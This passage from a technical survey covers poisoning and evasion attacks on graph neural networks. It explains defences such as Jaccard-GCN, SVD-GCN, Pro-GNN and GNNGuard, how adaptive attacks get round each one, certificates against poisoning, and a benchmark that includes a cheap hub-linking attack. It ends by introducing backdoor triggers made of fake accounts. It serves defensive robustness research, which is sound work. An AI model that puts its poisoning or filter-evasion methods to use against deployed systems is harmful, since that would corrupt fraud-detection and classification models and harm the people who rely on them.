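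Yoon and colleagues found that, on Citeseer, Metattack tends to target links between labelled and unlabelled nodes. This is a more promising clue, and it would give an operator with limited time a place to start checking. None of the four early defences described below treats the links of labelled nodes differently from others.

### A filter only needs unusual links

A defence can succeed without explaining the damage, as long as false links look different from real ones. Class membership helps tell them apart, because 88% of the false links join nodes from different classes, compared with about 20% of the real ones.

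Suppose an operator could identify and remove every link between different classes on Cora-ML. If Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, this would remove about 285 of its 322 added links. It would also remove about 1,600 real links, so only one in seven removed links would come from the attack. The other 37 added links would remain, and the 77 links that Meta-Self deleted would still be missing. The model would probably still do well, because all the remaining links would join nodes of the same class.

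The operator does not know the classes of most nodes and has to judge links by a substitute, such as whether the two nodes contain similar words. Attackers can look for false links that pass whatever test the operator chooses.

### Four early defences

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) rebuilt seven well-known defences in a common framework. Four of them illustrate the main ways a defence can use a trait that false links are thought to share.

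Wu and colleagues introduced Jaccard-GCN in 2019, after noticing that attacks tend to link nodes with dissimilar features. For each link in a citation graph, the defence divides the number of words that occur in both papers by the number that occur in at least one of them. It deletes the link if this Jaccard similarity is at or below a threshold, and then trains an ordinary GCN. Two papers with four words each, two of them shared, have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. With a threshold of zero, the defence deletes only links between papers that have no word in common. It can't be used on PolBlogs with the usual identity matrix as features, because no two blogs share a feature and it would delete every link.

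SVD-GCN, which Entezari and colleagues published in 2020, ignores the features and uses the graph's overall structure. A singular value decomposition splits the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The strong ones describe broad features such as densely linked groups, while the weak ones contain details. Entezari and colleagues observed that Nettack mainly alters the weak ones, so their defence keeps only the $r$ strongest:

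$$A = U\Sigma V^\top \approx U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top.$$

For example, suppose a graph has two groups of four nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and one false link between the groups. The approximation with $r = 2$ gives the false link a weight of 0.36, whereas the twelve real links keep weights of 0.74 to 0.76. It also gives small weights to pairs without a link. The resulting dense matrix has an entry for almost every pair of nodes, which takes too much memory on large graphs.

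Pro-GNN, introduced by Jin, Ma and colleagues in 2020, combines both traits and learns the graph along with the model. It starts with a copy $S$ of the adjacency matrix and trains a GCN on it. At regular intervals, it also takes a gradient step on $S$ itself to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \beta_1\lVert S-A\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2.$$

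The second term keeps the learned graph close to the given one, and the third penalises links between dissimilar nodes. After each step, Pro-GNN reduces all singular values of $S$ by a constant, which removes the weakest patterns, and then reduces all entries by another constant, which removes the weakest links. Training is slow because it repeatedly decomposes the whole matrix.

GNNGuard, by Zhang and Zitnik (2020), applies its test inside the network, before each layer. It computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of two linked nodes and ignores the link if the similarity is below 0.1. It then rescales the remaining similarities to sum to 1 for each node, adds a self-loop, and applies the exponential function. A learned factor mixes the result with the weights from the previous layer.

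Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. GNNGuard drops the third, rescales the other two similarities to 0.67 and 0.33, and takes their exponentials, which are 1.95 and 1.40. The first neighbour was twice as similar as the second but now counts only 1.4 times as much. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 1 and 2.72, so no surviving neighbour can outweigh another by more than a factor of 2.72 at this step. This version of GNNGuard, which follows the published code rather than the paper's formulas, therefore works mostly as a filter.

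### Attacks that know the defence

Researchers usually tested such defences by computing an attack on an ordinary GCN and then training the defended model on the changed graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that this does not measure how well a defence withstands an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defence. They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against adaptive attacks.

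They chose one defence for nearly every type in their classification, usually the most cited, before running any experiments. Besides the four above, these were:

- RGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values.
- GRAND, which trains on many copies of the data with randomly deleted features and rewards consistent predictions.
- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so that outliers count less.

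The attacker in these tests knew everything, including the defence and the model's weights. The attacker's changes were limited only in number and were not checked for whether they would be noticed. Attacks on all nodes could change up to 15% of the edges, while attacks on a single node could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. The single-node attacks used 120 targets per data split, chosen to cover nodes with few and many edges.

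To make the comparison fair to the defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned most of them to be more robust against the new attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

Finding an adaptive attack took about half an hour against Jaccard-GCN and three days against SVD-GCN. The main changes for the four early defences were as follows.

| Defence | How the attack adapts |
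|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Consider only links that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Prefer links that survive the low-rank approximation |
| Pro-GNN | Leave out the costly low-rank step and attack several models trained from different random weights |
| GNNGuard | Compute gradients even for links that the filter would drop |

SVD-GCN needed the most thought, because the decomposition makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with a simple estimate during the attack. They kept the approximation of the original graph fixed and multiplied each changed link by a weight

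$$W_{ij} = \tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where the matrix $P$ projects onto the strongest patterns. $P_{jj}$ is close to 1 if those patterns can represent a change at node $j$ on its own, and close to 0 if the approximation would erase it. The attack could then search for harmful changes among those that would survive. For the final evaluation, they always used the complete defence.

Changes computed against one trained copy of Pro-GNN were harmful only if the victim started training from the same random weights. The attack overcame this by picking one of several trained copies at random for each gradient step.

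For poisoning, they also introduced a stronger version of Metattack called Meta-PGD. It adjusts all changes together, as PGD does, but uses Metattack's gradient through the training steps.

### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise each result as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on all nodes, they count only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links, because an operator would do better to discard the graph once accuracy falls below that level.

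Measured this way, robustness was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN, across both poisoning and evasion. Accuracy also fell clearly in both settings, for attacks on single nodes and on all nodes. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

This figure is the relative drop in a defended model's average accuracy lead over the network without links. If an adaptive attack reduces that lead from 20 points to 12 over the same budgets, the measure falls by 40% but accuracy falls by only 8 points. However, the transferred attacks in this comparison were already stronger than those in most earlier papers, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tried several for each budget and kept the best.

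Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN when each model faced its strongest attack on all nodes. Most of the others did about as well as the GCN. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and it was smaller than originally reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML, so a defence that works on one graph may not work on another.

SVD-GCN failed, with its accuracy on Cora-ML dropping to 24% and 9%. The first figure is apparently for poisoning with 2.5% of the edges changed, and the second for evasion with 5% changed. Random guessing among seven equally large classes would be right 14% of the time.

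The poisoning results depend on how the attacker optimises the changes. In attacks on all nodes, Metattack and Meta-PGD were usually the most effective for poisoning, and PGD was best for evasion. If the attacker trained the surrogate with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, instead of plain gradient descent, Metattack was weaker than reusing changes computed for evasion. For single targets, Mujkanovic and colleagues computed changes against fixed model weights, as in the Nettack experiments, so the defences may be weaker against targeted poisoning than these results suggest.

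An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist. This limit is probably closer to the actual robustness for the GCN, which many researchers have attacked for years, than for defences that a single team attacked for a few days. The comparison may therefore still make the defences look more robust than they are, relative to the GCN.

These experiments used two small citation graphs because most of the defences cannot handle larger ones. For a graph of 169,000 arXiv papers, Mujkanovic and colleagues built a variant of Jaccard-GCN that compares continuous features by cosine similarity. This variant was somewhat more robust than a GCN against a transferred attack and slightly less robust against an adaptive one.

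Assuming an attacker who knows everything sets a demanding standard. A fraudster seldom knows which defence a platform uses, and many of the defences did resist the original Nettack, so a filter may be worth having against such attackers. But keeping the filter secret is weak protection, because an attacker who guesses correctly can defeat it in half an hour. Attackers do not always need to guess, since graphs poisoned to defeat Pro-GNN also harmed several other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their changed graphs as a minimum test for new defences. They warn that passing it proves little, since SVD-GCN would partly pass if the graphs designed against it were left out.

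The study leaves out adversarial training, in which the operator trains the model on graphs that an attack keeps changing, so that it learns to withstand such changes. This method needs a clean graph to start from. If the graph already contains false links, the training would make predictions based on them harder to change, which could reinforce the attack. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* later reported that the method can be a state-of-the-art defence against changes to links if the experiment separates training and test data properly and the model can learn how far to spread information along the links. That result concerns attacks on a trained model, so it does not resolve the problem with poisoned graphs.

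### The traits change with the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues also compared the links that their strongest adapted attacks changed for each model, which gives new evidence on what harmful links have in common.

Against SVD-GCN, the attacks connected nodes that already had very many links, because the strongest patterns of the adjacency matrix, which the defence keeps, can represent changes there. Against GNNGuard, they linked nodes with very similar features and deleted more links than usual. In both cases, the attacks avoided the trait that the defence relies on to filter out harmful edges.

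Attacks on SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC also used more links within a class than attacks on the GCN did. These defences evidently blocked some of the links between classes, so the attacker had to use others. Attacks on Jaccard-GCN, however, linked different classes just as often as attacks on an undefended GCN, but only between papers with at least one word in common. Papers on different topics often share a word, so the filter hardly restricted the attacker.

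The idea behind SVD-GCN is doubtful for a second reason. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective attacks on an ordinary GCN can alter the strong patterns in the adjacency matrix as well as the weak ones. Entezari and colleagues had observed a property of Nettack's changes that other harmful changes do not share.

Dissimilar features and changes to weak patterns are therefore traits of particular attacks on undefended models, not of harmful links in general. Across all the models, however, the strongest attacks added more links than they deleted. But a newly added false link looks no different from a newly added real one, so this helps only an operator who has kept an earlier copy of the graph.

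### Newer filters

Research on cleaning the graph before training has continued under the name "purification". *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tests a filter that resembles Jaccard-GCN but represents each node's text with a vector from a language model, which captures meaning rather than just shared words. The filter removes edges that do not fit their surroundings.

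A GCN with this filter was considerably more accurate than an undefended one on poisoned versions of Pubmed and the citation graph Tape-arxiv23. In some cases it was also more accurate than a GCN trained on the clean graph. This could be because the filter also removed real links between different classes, as in the calculation for Cora-ML above. If so, part of the gain comes from making the graph easier to classify and is weak evidence that the filter resists attacks.

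The result depends on the threshold, which usually needs to be lower for graphs with high homophily. An operator with a poisoned graph can't directly measure what its homophily was before the attack. An attacker who knows the language model could also search for links between nodes of different classes whose texts look similar enough to pass.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, train a separate network, GPR-GAE, to clean the graph, rather than choosing a trait by hand. It learns to reconstruct the graph from several views that collect information over different distances, and it cleans the graph in several steps. An operator can place it in front of any classifier. They report state-of-the-art robustness against changes to the edges.

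*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) proposes ProGAP, a purifier that is supposed to apply what it has learned about attacks in one domain to another. This addresses a weakness of earlier defences, whose success varied considerably between two citation graphs. But although such a purifier learns the traits of false links from examples, an attacker who has a copy of it can still search for links that it keeps, just as with a purifier that uses a fixed rule.

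### What a guarantee against poisoning states

A robustness certificate would end this contest for attacks within a stated budget by proving that none of them can alter the prediction for a particular node. For poisoning, the proof has to cover retraining. If $\Phi(G)$ is again the set of permitted changed graphs, it must show that for every $\hat G \in \Phi(G)$, a model trained on $\hat G$ gives the node the same class as the model trained on $G$.

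A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly without an attack and for which the proof succeeds. If the proof fails for a node, an attack may still be impossible.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, developed such a certificate, QPCert, for changes to node features. The difficulty is the one that attackers face as well, since the proof has to take into account how training responds to every possible change. QPCert avoids this by replacing the network with a model whose training is easier to describe:

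1. As a network becomes infinitely wide, training it with a suitable loss becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine. Everything this machine learns about the graph comes from a matrix $Q$, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one node affects the prediction for another.
2. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem. As in Mei and Zhu's attack, equations that hold exactly at the learner's optimum can therefore replace the training step.
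3. The attacker's limited control over the features gives an upper and a lower bound for each entry of $Q$.
4. A solver looks for the worst case within these bounds.

For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{sgn}(\hat p_t)\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,\tilde Q_{ti}.$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the original score of the test node $t$, $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training assigns to it, and $\tilde Q_{ti}$ is the changed matrix entry for the two nodes. If the minimum is positive, the attacker cannot change the prediction's sign, so the node is certified.

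The third step starts from products of feature vectors. If an attacker can change each feature of node $i$ by at most $\delta$, and node $j$ is safe, the product of their feature vectors changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of $j$'s features. QPCert treats each entry of $Q$ as if the attacker could push it to its limit independently of the others. No real attack could reach all these limits at once, so the certificate is conservative. The solver's problem has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables for $m$ labelled nodes. With 20 labelled nodes, there are 541 variables, of which 40 are binary. The binary variables largely determine the running time, which restricts the method to graphs with few labels.

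Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers in each and 1,215 unlabelled ones. In one experiment, the attacker could change the features of 10% of the unlabelled papers. For budgets of up to about $\delta = 0.1$, nearly all the graph neural networks had a higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores the links. This is a strong result because the network without links never trains on unlabelled papers, so this attack cannot affect it. QPCert also certified some nodes when the attacker could change every labelled paper slightly.

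In artificial graphs with known properties, more links improved certified accuracy when $\delta$ was below 0.05 but reduced it for larger changes. Gosch and colleagues also compared the certificate with an actual attack. The limits given by the two were close for small $\delta$ but further apart for large $\delta$, so the certificate is less informative about strong attacks.

QPCert's guarantee holds only if the operator knows which nodes are safe from manipulation. The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and holds with high probability for wide finite ones. The most important assumption is that the attacker can change features but not links, so the guarantee does not cover Metattack, or Nettack when it changes links. It does cover backdoor attacks that alter the test node's features.

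### A certificate that covers links

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, cover changes to links, nodes and features with a much simpler argument. Their method, PGNNCert, does not analyse training at all. It limits how many models a false link can reach:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that scatters its inputs evenly, assigns every link to one of $S$ subgraphs. Each subgraph contains all the nodes and features but only its own share of the links.
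2. The operator trains a separate classifier on each subgraph.
3. The classifiers vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting a link changes only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class $a$ has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $n_b$, the prediction is safe from up to

$$P = \left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-\mathbb{1}(a>b)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed links. The last term in the numerator is 0 or 1 and settles ties. With 60 classifiers and a vote of 41 to 12, for example, no 14 changes to the links can alter the result. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, and 28 is less than 29.

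The theorem covers models that are trained on a poisoned graph and then make predictions on the unchanged one. The same count holds if the false links remain at test time, because each one lies in a subgraph whose vote the attacker already controls.

Adding a fake node or changing a node's features counts against the budget once for each of the node's links. Li, Pang and colleagues assume that the nodes an attacker adds or deletes are unlabelled. Feature changes need the same restriction, because a labelled node is used for training in every subgraph, so changing its features could alter all the classifiers at once. A second version of the method divides the graph by nodes instead of links. Li and colleagues report that it did significantly better than an earlier certificate against injected nodes.

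PGNNCert works with any graph neural network and its guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but each classifier sees only a small part of the graph. Even a unanimous vote certifies a node against only half as many changes as there are subgraphs. Certifying a node against the 399 changes that Metattack makes on Cora-ML would therefore take about 800 subgraphs with ten edges each. A budget of 5% of the edges requires at least one subgraph for every ten edges, whatever the size of the graph.

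Nettack's budget is easier to withstand. It is about eight changes for an average paper in Cora-ML, which requires a lead of 16 or 17 votes. But if there are 60 subgraphs, the paper's five or six links fall into at most six of them. In the other 54 or more, the paper has no neighbours, so the classifier can use only its words. A large lead is therefore most likely for papers whose words already reveal their topic, which are the papers where links matter least.

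## How strong the attacks are under equal testing

Most of the success rates reported so far come from the inventors of the attacks, who chose the targets, the budget and the victim's settings. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tests six published attacks on single nodes with the same procedure: Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, GOttack, FGA and SGA. FGA changes whichever link has the largest gradient. SGA, also known as SGAttack, searches only a small subgraph around the target. The benchmark also tests a simple baseline called L1D-RND. It leaves out Metattack and other global attacks, so its results apply only to attacks on single targets.

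### The procedure

Three of the six graphs are the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which have high homophily. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages with links between them. The sixth is the arXiv citation graph, with 169,343 papers. On each of the five smaller graphs, the researchers drew five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For each split they proceeded as follows:

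1. Train the victim on the clean graph with every combination of settings from a fixed list, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Tune the attacker's surrogate in the same way.
2. Choose 50 test nodes that the victim classifies correctly.
3. Attack each node separately, starting from the clean graph, with a budget of one to five links.
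4. Test the trained victim on the changed graph (evasion), then retrain it on that graph and test it again (poisoning).

Steps 2 to 4 were repeated three times per split. The whole study took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them only to choose settings. The attacker never knows the victim model. SGA uses a linear model as its surrogate, and the other published attacks use a GCN.

The benchmark reports the share of targets that the victim misclassifies, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

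### First on citation graphs, last on Wikipedia graphs

With one changed link, Nettack made the victim misclassify 27.76% of the targets in evasion and 32.48% in poisoning, averaged over the three citation graphs and four undefended models. The difference is 4.72 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms, though the paper calls it a relative increase of 4.72%.

The increase comes entirely from the two small graphs. The rate rose from 26.65% to 32.56% on Cora and from 26.06% to 34.79% on Citeseer, but fell slightly on Pubmed, from 31.03% to 30.09%. Geisler and colleagues had similarly found that retraining made PR-BCD stronger on small graphs and weaker on a large one.

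The false link may not have caused all of the increase. The targets are nodes that the first trained model classified correctly, and ten of the 50 are those it classified correctly by the smallest margin. Unless the second training run starts from the same random weights, the resulting model could misclassify a few of these even on the clean graph.

When the seven attacks were used for poisoning on the citation graphs, Nettack had the best average rank over all five budgets, at 1.65, followed by FGA at 3.23. The next table shows the share of targets that a retrained GCN misclassified after five changes.

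| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 63.1% | 63.3% | 58.4% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| FGA | 65.1% | 63.7% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 72.4% |
| PGD | 58.5% | 57.7% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 65.7% |
| PR-BCD | 63.7% | 63.7% | 54.4% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| SGA | 63.7% | 60.3% | 54.4% | 59.1% | 66.4% |
| GOttack | 63.2% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| L1D-RND | 34.7% | 42.9% | 23.2% | 68.1% | 71.5% |

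On Cora, five of the six published attacks are within two points of one another, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Nettack's lead comes from its results against other victim models. Against GraphSAGE on Cora, for example, Nettack succeeded on 70.9% of the targets with five changes, compared with 63.9% for FGA and 61.5% for PR-BCD. Some of the ranks mean little because the results vary so much. Against GIN on Pubmed, Nettack's success rate of 56.5% has a standard deviation of 26 points.

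Nettack ranked last on the two Wikipedia graphs. The paper's text reports an average rank of 5.48 for it there, but the tables show an average rank between 6.8 and 7 out of 7 for every undefended model. A larger budget did not help. On Squirrel, Nettack misled the GCN on 2.8% of targets with one change and 2.3% with five. FGA was the strongest attack on these graphs overall.

The kind of neighbour each attack chooses may explain the difference. Nettack and GOttack probably both tend to choose neighbours with few links, and both did badly. L1D-RND links the target to well-connected nodes and did well. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

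Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to score every change exactly because gradients can be misleading. In these results, exact scoring was barely more effective than FGA's gradients against a GCN on citation graphs. It also took about 40 times as long on Cora, at 63 seconds for five changes to each of 50 targets.

### How the choice of targets inflated success

The Nettack paper chose half of its targets by classification margin and half at random, and many later studies copied this selection. Most nodes in a citation graph have few links, so random selection rarely picks well-connected nodes, and the reported averages describe nodes that are easy to attack.

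The benchmark instead uses five groups of ten nodes: those with the most links, those with the fewest, those with the largest margins, those with the smallest, and a random group. In the citation graphs, attacks on undefended models succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links. The table shows how quickly success falls as the number of links rises. Its figures are averages over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD on the four undefended models, without retraining.

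| Links of the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, Cora | 88% | 79% | 61% | 31% | 18% |
| Misclassified, Citeseer | 84% | 71% | 47% | 35% | 1% |

Including the two groups chosen by degree lowered the average success rate by 9.8 points. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. It reached 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on Pubmed with two changes.

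The new average overstates how well a typical paper resists attack, because the ten best-connected papers make up 0.4% of Cora but a fifth of the benchmark's targets. The rates for each group are more informative than either average.

The budget matters as much as the selection. Nettack had succeeded even on most hubs, the nodes with very many links, but it used the usual budget of $d + 2$ changes. The benchmark allows at most five changes for any target. The two results are compatible because an attacker can mislead the model about a hub, but only with many more changes. Single false links should therefore do much less harm in a social network, where people often have dozens of contacts, than they do on Cora.

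### Tuned and untuned victims

Earlier studies often fixed the victim's settings in advance instead of choosing them on validation data, as an operator would. Repeating the attacks on victims with fixed settings changed the success rate by 5.19 points on average and by about 20 in extreme cases, which is more than the gap between most of the attacks.

Tuning a model can make it easier or harder to attack. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were usually easier to attack, and SGA's success against a retrained GIN was 15 points higher on average. On Pubmed, tuning made GraphSAGE more robust, lowering Nettack's success after retraining by 6 to 19 points. An evaluation without tuning can therefore overstate or understate an attack's strength, and nobody can correct for the error afterwards.

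### A baseline that needs no surrogate

L1D-RND trains no model and uses no labels. For each change it tosses a coin:

- To add a link, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target and picks the one with the most links.
- To remove a link, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, it adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and everything linked to it, and it cuts the link to the neighbour with the highest total.

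Making one change to each of 50 targets on Pubmed took 1.8 seconds in total, compared with about three minutes for PR-BCD, seven minutes for Nettack and more than an hour for PGD.

The baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on citation graphs, but against defended models it had the highest success rate in 18 of 45 poisoning settings and 19 of 45 evasion settings. The 45 settings combine three defended models, three graphs and five budgets, although the benchmark includes nine defences. Nettack still had the best average rank across the defences on these graphs.

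Many of the baseline's wins came against GRAND, one of only two defences that kept an advantage in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. On Cora, with fixed weights and five changes, L1D-RND made GRAND misclassify 72.0% of the targets, compared with 51.7% for Nettack and 21.1% for GOttack. GRAND was much more vulnerable to L1D-RND than an undefended GCN, which misclassified only 32.1%. This may be because GRAND spreads features over up to eight hops in these experiments, so a link to a hub could expose the target to a large part of the graph.

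The researchers suggest that defences built to resist optimised attacks may fail against changes of a different kind. In a further test, a version that only adds links often matched or beat the full baseline, so most of the harm seems to come from the link to a hub. Anyone developing a defence should at least try this attack, because it takes almost no compute to run.

### What the benchmark can say about defences

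GNNGuard, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features, had the lowest error of the nine defences on the citation graphs. With one change, attacks misled it on 5.01% of the targets in evasion and 5.92% in poisoning. With five changes, the average over both settings was 17.61%. RobustGCN, the RGCN of the previous section, had the highest error, at 28.76% with one change and 55.57% with five.

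On Chameleon, GNNGuard's error was zero for every attack and budget, but only because it removed all the links. It did so because the features of linked pages differ so much. False links therefore could not affect its predictions, and it classified each page by its features alone, without any useful information the graph might have provided. On Squirrel, the other Wikipedia graph, attacks that made a single change succeeded against GNNGuard on 31.36% of the targets.

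The rate does not measure how many nodes the victim got wrong before the attack, because all targets are nodes it classified correctly at the start. A useless model that puts every node in the same class would therefore also score zero. Low rates on heterophilous graphs, such as the roughly 2% for the defence RUNG in evasion, need to be checked against accuracy on the clean graph.

Attacks against GRAND succeeded on 19.05% of the targets in the citation graphs and 3.33% in the Wikipedia graphs. This fall means that the attacks succeeded less often, so one passage in the paper's appendix is wrong to describe it as a sharp deterioration of the defence. GRAND may still be a poor classifier on the Wikipedia graphs, but the attack success rate doesn't measure that.

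A more serious limitation of the defence ranking is that the benchmark excludes attacks designed against each defence. The researchers argue that in practice neither side knows the other's method. As an exception, they ran PR-BCD directly against two of the defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, but this made little difference and in some cases weakened the attack. Against a retrained RobustGCN on Cora, PR-BCD with two changes succeeded on 50.0% of the targets when it used the defended model itself and on 57.2% when it used an ordinary GCN. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the lower figure evidently means that PR-BCD was poorly adapted to the defence.

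GNNGuard therefore ranks first only against attackers who, unlike those in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, do not know that the operator uses it. When a defence fails in the benchmark, as GRAND does against a crude baseline, that is good evidence that it is weak, but a high score is poor evidence of strength.

### Most attacks do not finish on a larger graph

The researchers stopped any experiment that would have taken more than 120 hours. On the arXiv graph, only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA finished, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA ran out of memory because it needed more than 100 GB. Nettack took about 20 minutes to find one change for one target.

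SGA was clearly the strongest of the three attacks. After retraining, one change made the GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets, and five changes made it misclassify 58.7%. For GraphSAGE, the figures were 40.0% and 74.7%. With five changes, PR-BCD reached only 39.3% on the GCN and 26.0% on GraphSAGE, although it was built for large graphs. L1D-RND did about as well as PR-BCD on the GCN and better on GraphSAGE, at 34.7%.

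In experiments by Geisler and colleagues, PR-BCD misled a retrained GCN on 82% of its targets in the same graph. The budget was a quarter of each target's links, or three to four changes for an average paper, so a smaller budget does not explain the lower rate in the benchmark. The benchmark rate is more likely lower because the attacker has to use a surrogate and many of the targets are hubs.

The arXiv results come from a single split of the data. The graph is still small by industry standards, according to the benchmark paper, but the best-known attacks cannot run on it in reasonable time.

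### Features from language models

Most of these experiments represent a paper by the words it contains. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tests whether using vectors from a language model instead changes the outcome. It combines eight ways of producing the vectors with three graph neural networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), which gives 24 victim models. Six attacks change the links, three of them targeted and three global, and three more change the text by altering characters, words or whole sentences. Every victim model trains on the poisoned data.

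Victim models with language-model features were more accurate after poisoning than a baseline with simple word features. They also lost a smaller share of their original accuracy, so the result does not just reflect a better starting point. The advantage was greatest when the attacker made many changes. A likely reason is that these features reveal more about a node's class, so the model relies less on the links. Combining false links with altered text did more damage than either alone.

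The language models may have seen the test papers and their topics during training, so the study includes Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph released after many of the models. The gains in robustness showed no systematic connection with such leaks.

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of data, with ten graphs of papers, web pages, social media users and products. It compares ordinary graph neural networks, defended ones, and GraphLLMs, in which a large language model takes part in the classification. The first two groups use text vectors from the language model RoBERTa. One of the GraphLLMs, SFT-neighbor, is fine-tuned to predict a node's class from its text and that of its neighbours.

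They used large budgets. For poisoning, they changed 30% of the links in one experiment and replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes in another. They left Metattack out of the main comparison because they found it was too weak or transferred poorly to other models. With weak attacks, the ranking of the defences mostly reflected their accuracy on clean data. The poor transfer is a further sign that Metattack's strength depends on the victim, and it fits Metattack's uneven results against graph attention networks.

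GNNGuard again did well with text vectors instead of word lists, ranking among the best models against false links added at test time, probably because better vectors make it easier to tell whether two texts belong together. But because GNNGuard relies on the text, it held up worse than plain GCNs when the attacker replaced the text. When the false links were present during training, the best models were APPNP, GPRGNN and EvenNet, which can draw on nodes many hops away.

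The GraphLLMs were robust to false links at test time but were more vulnerable to poisoned training data. On Citeseer, replacing the training text lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy by 25%, while most graph neural networks lost 5% to 10%. A graph neural network can still use the unchanged text of a training node's neighbours, whereas SFT-neighbor learns more directly from the false text.

The two studies are compatible because they use the language model differently. A language model makes poisoning harder when it only supplies the features, but it is more vulnerable when it learns the classification task from poisoned text. In the main experiments of both studies, the attackers do not know the victim model. Lei and colleagues even computed their test-time changes to the links with a surrogate model that represents text only as word counts. An attacker who searched for false links between nodes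 with similar text vectors might do considerably better.

### Who could see the graph and its labels

All the published attacks in the benchmark assume that the attacker sees the complete graph, its features and the training labels. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* defends this assumption for citation networks, where anyone can look up papers, references and research topics on services such as Google Scholar, while the model stays secret. The argument is reasonable, but an attacker would still have to guess which papers the operator used as training examples.

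The argument is much weaker for fraud detection, which the same study cites as a reason to worry. Only the platform sees all the transactions between its customers, and its labels record which accounts its investigators found fraudulent. A fraudster knows their own accounts and perhaps a few that the platform has blocked. Someone with access to the rest would probably be an employee or have broken into the database, and could do more direct damage than adding a few links.

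A social network is somewhere in between. Outsiders can often collect public profiles and contacts, but not the platform's internal judgement of which accounts are spam. The study still assumes full knowledge, to test models against strong attacks.

L1D-RND is the most realistic attack in the benchmark in this respect. An outsider can run the version that only adds links without labels or a surrogate model, and needs only a way to connect the target to a popular account. On Cora, the full baseline misled a retrained GCN on 15.5% of the targets with one change and 34.7% with five, each about half of Nettack's rate. An attacker who knows very little can therefore still do much of the damage on a small graph.

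None of the studies discussed here documents an attack on a graph neural network in live use. They all use research datasets or recorded data, and the KDD-CUP attacks took place in a competition. Fake accounts and fake reviews exist, but the papers mention them as motives for the research and do not show that anyone used them to poison a graph model. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an operator may not notice a few false links among millions and has little reason to disclose an attack it does notice.

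## From poisoning to backdoors on graphs

Nettack must run a new search for every target, and the target must already be in the graph, so it can't help a fraudster who wants accounts opened next month to pass as honest. A backdoor attack would let the fraudster do this. The attacker poisons the training data once, so that the model learns to associate a trigger with a chosen class, and can later attach the trigger to any node to move it into that class.

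*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a trigger made of fake social network accounts that link to the users the attacker wants misclassified. The paper's attack, UGBA, uses a trigger of three fake nodes. It targets node classification, so it can be compared directly with Nettack and Metattack.

### Two threat models compared

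| | Nettack and Metattack | UGBA |
|---|---|---|
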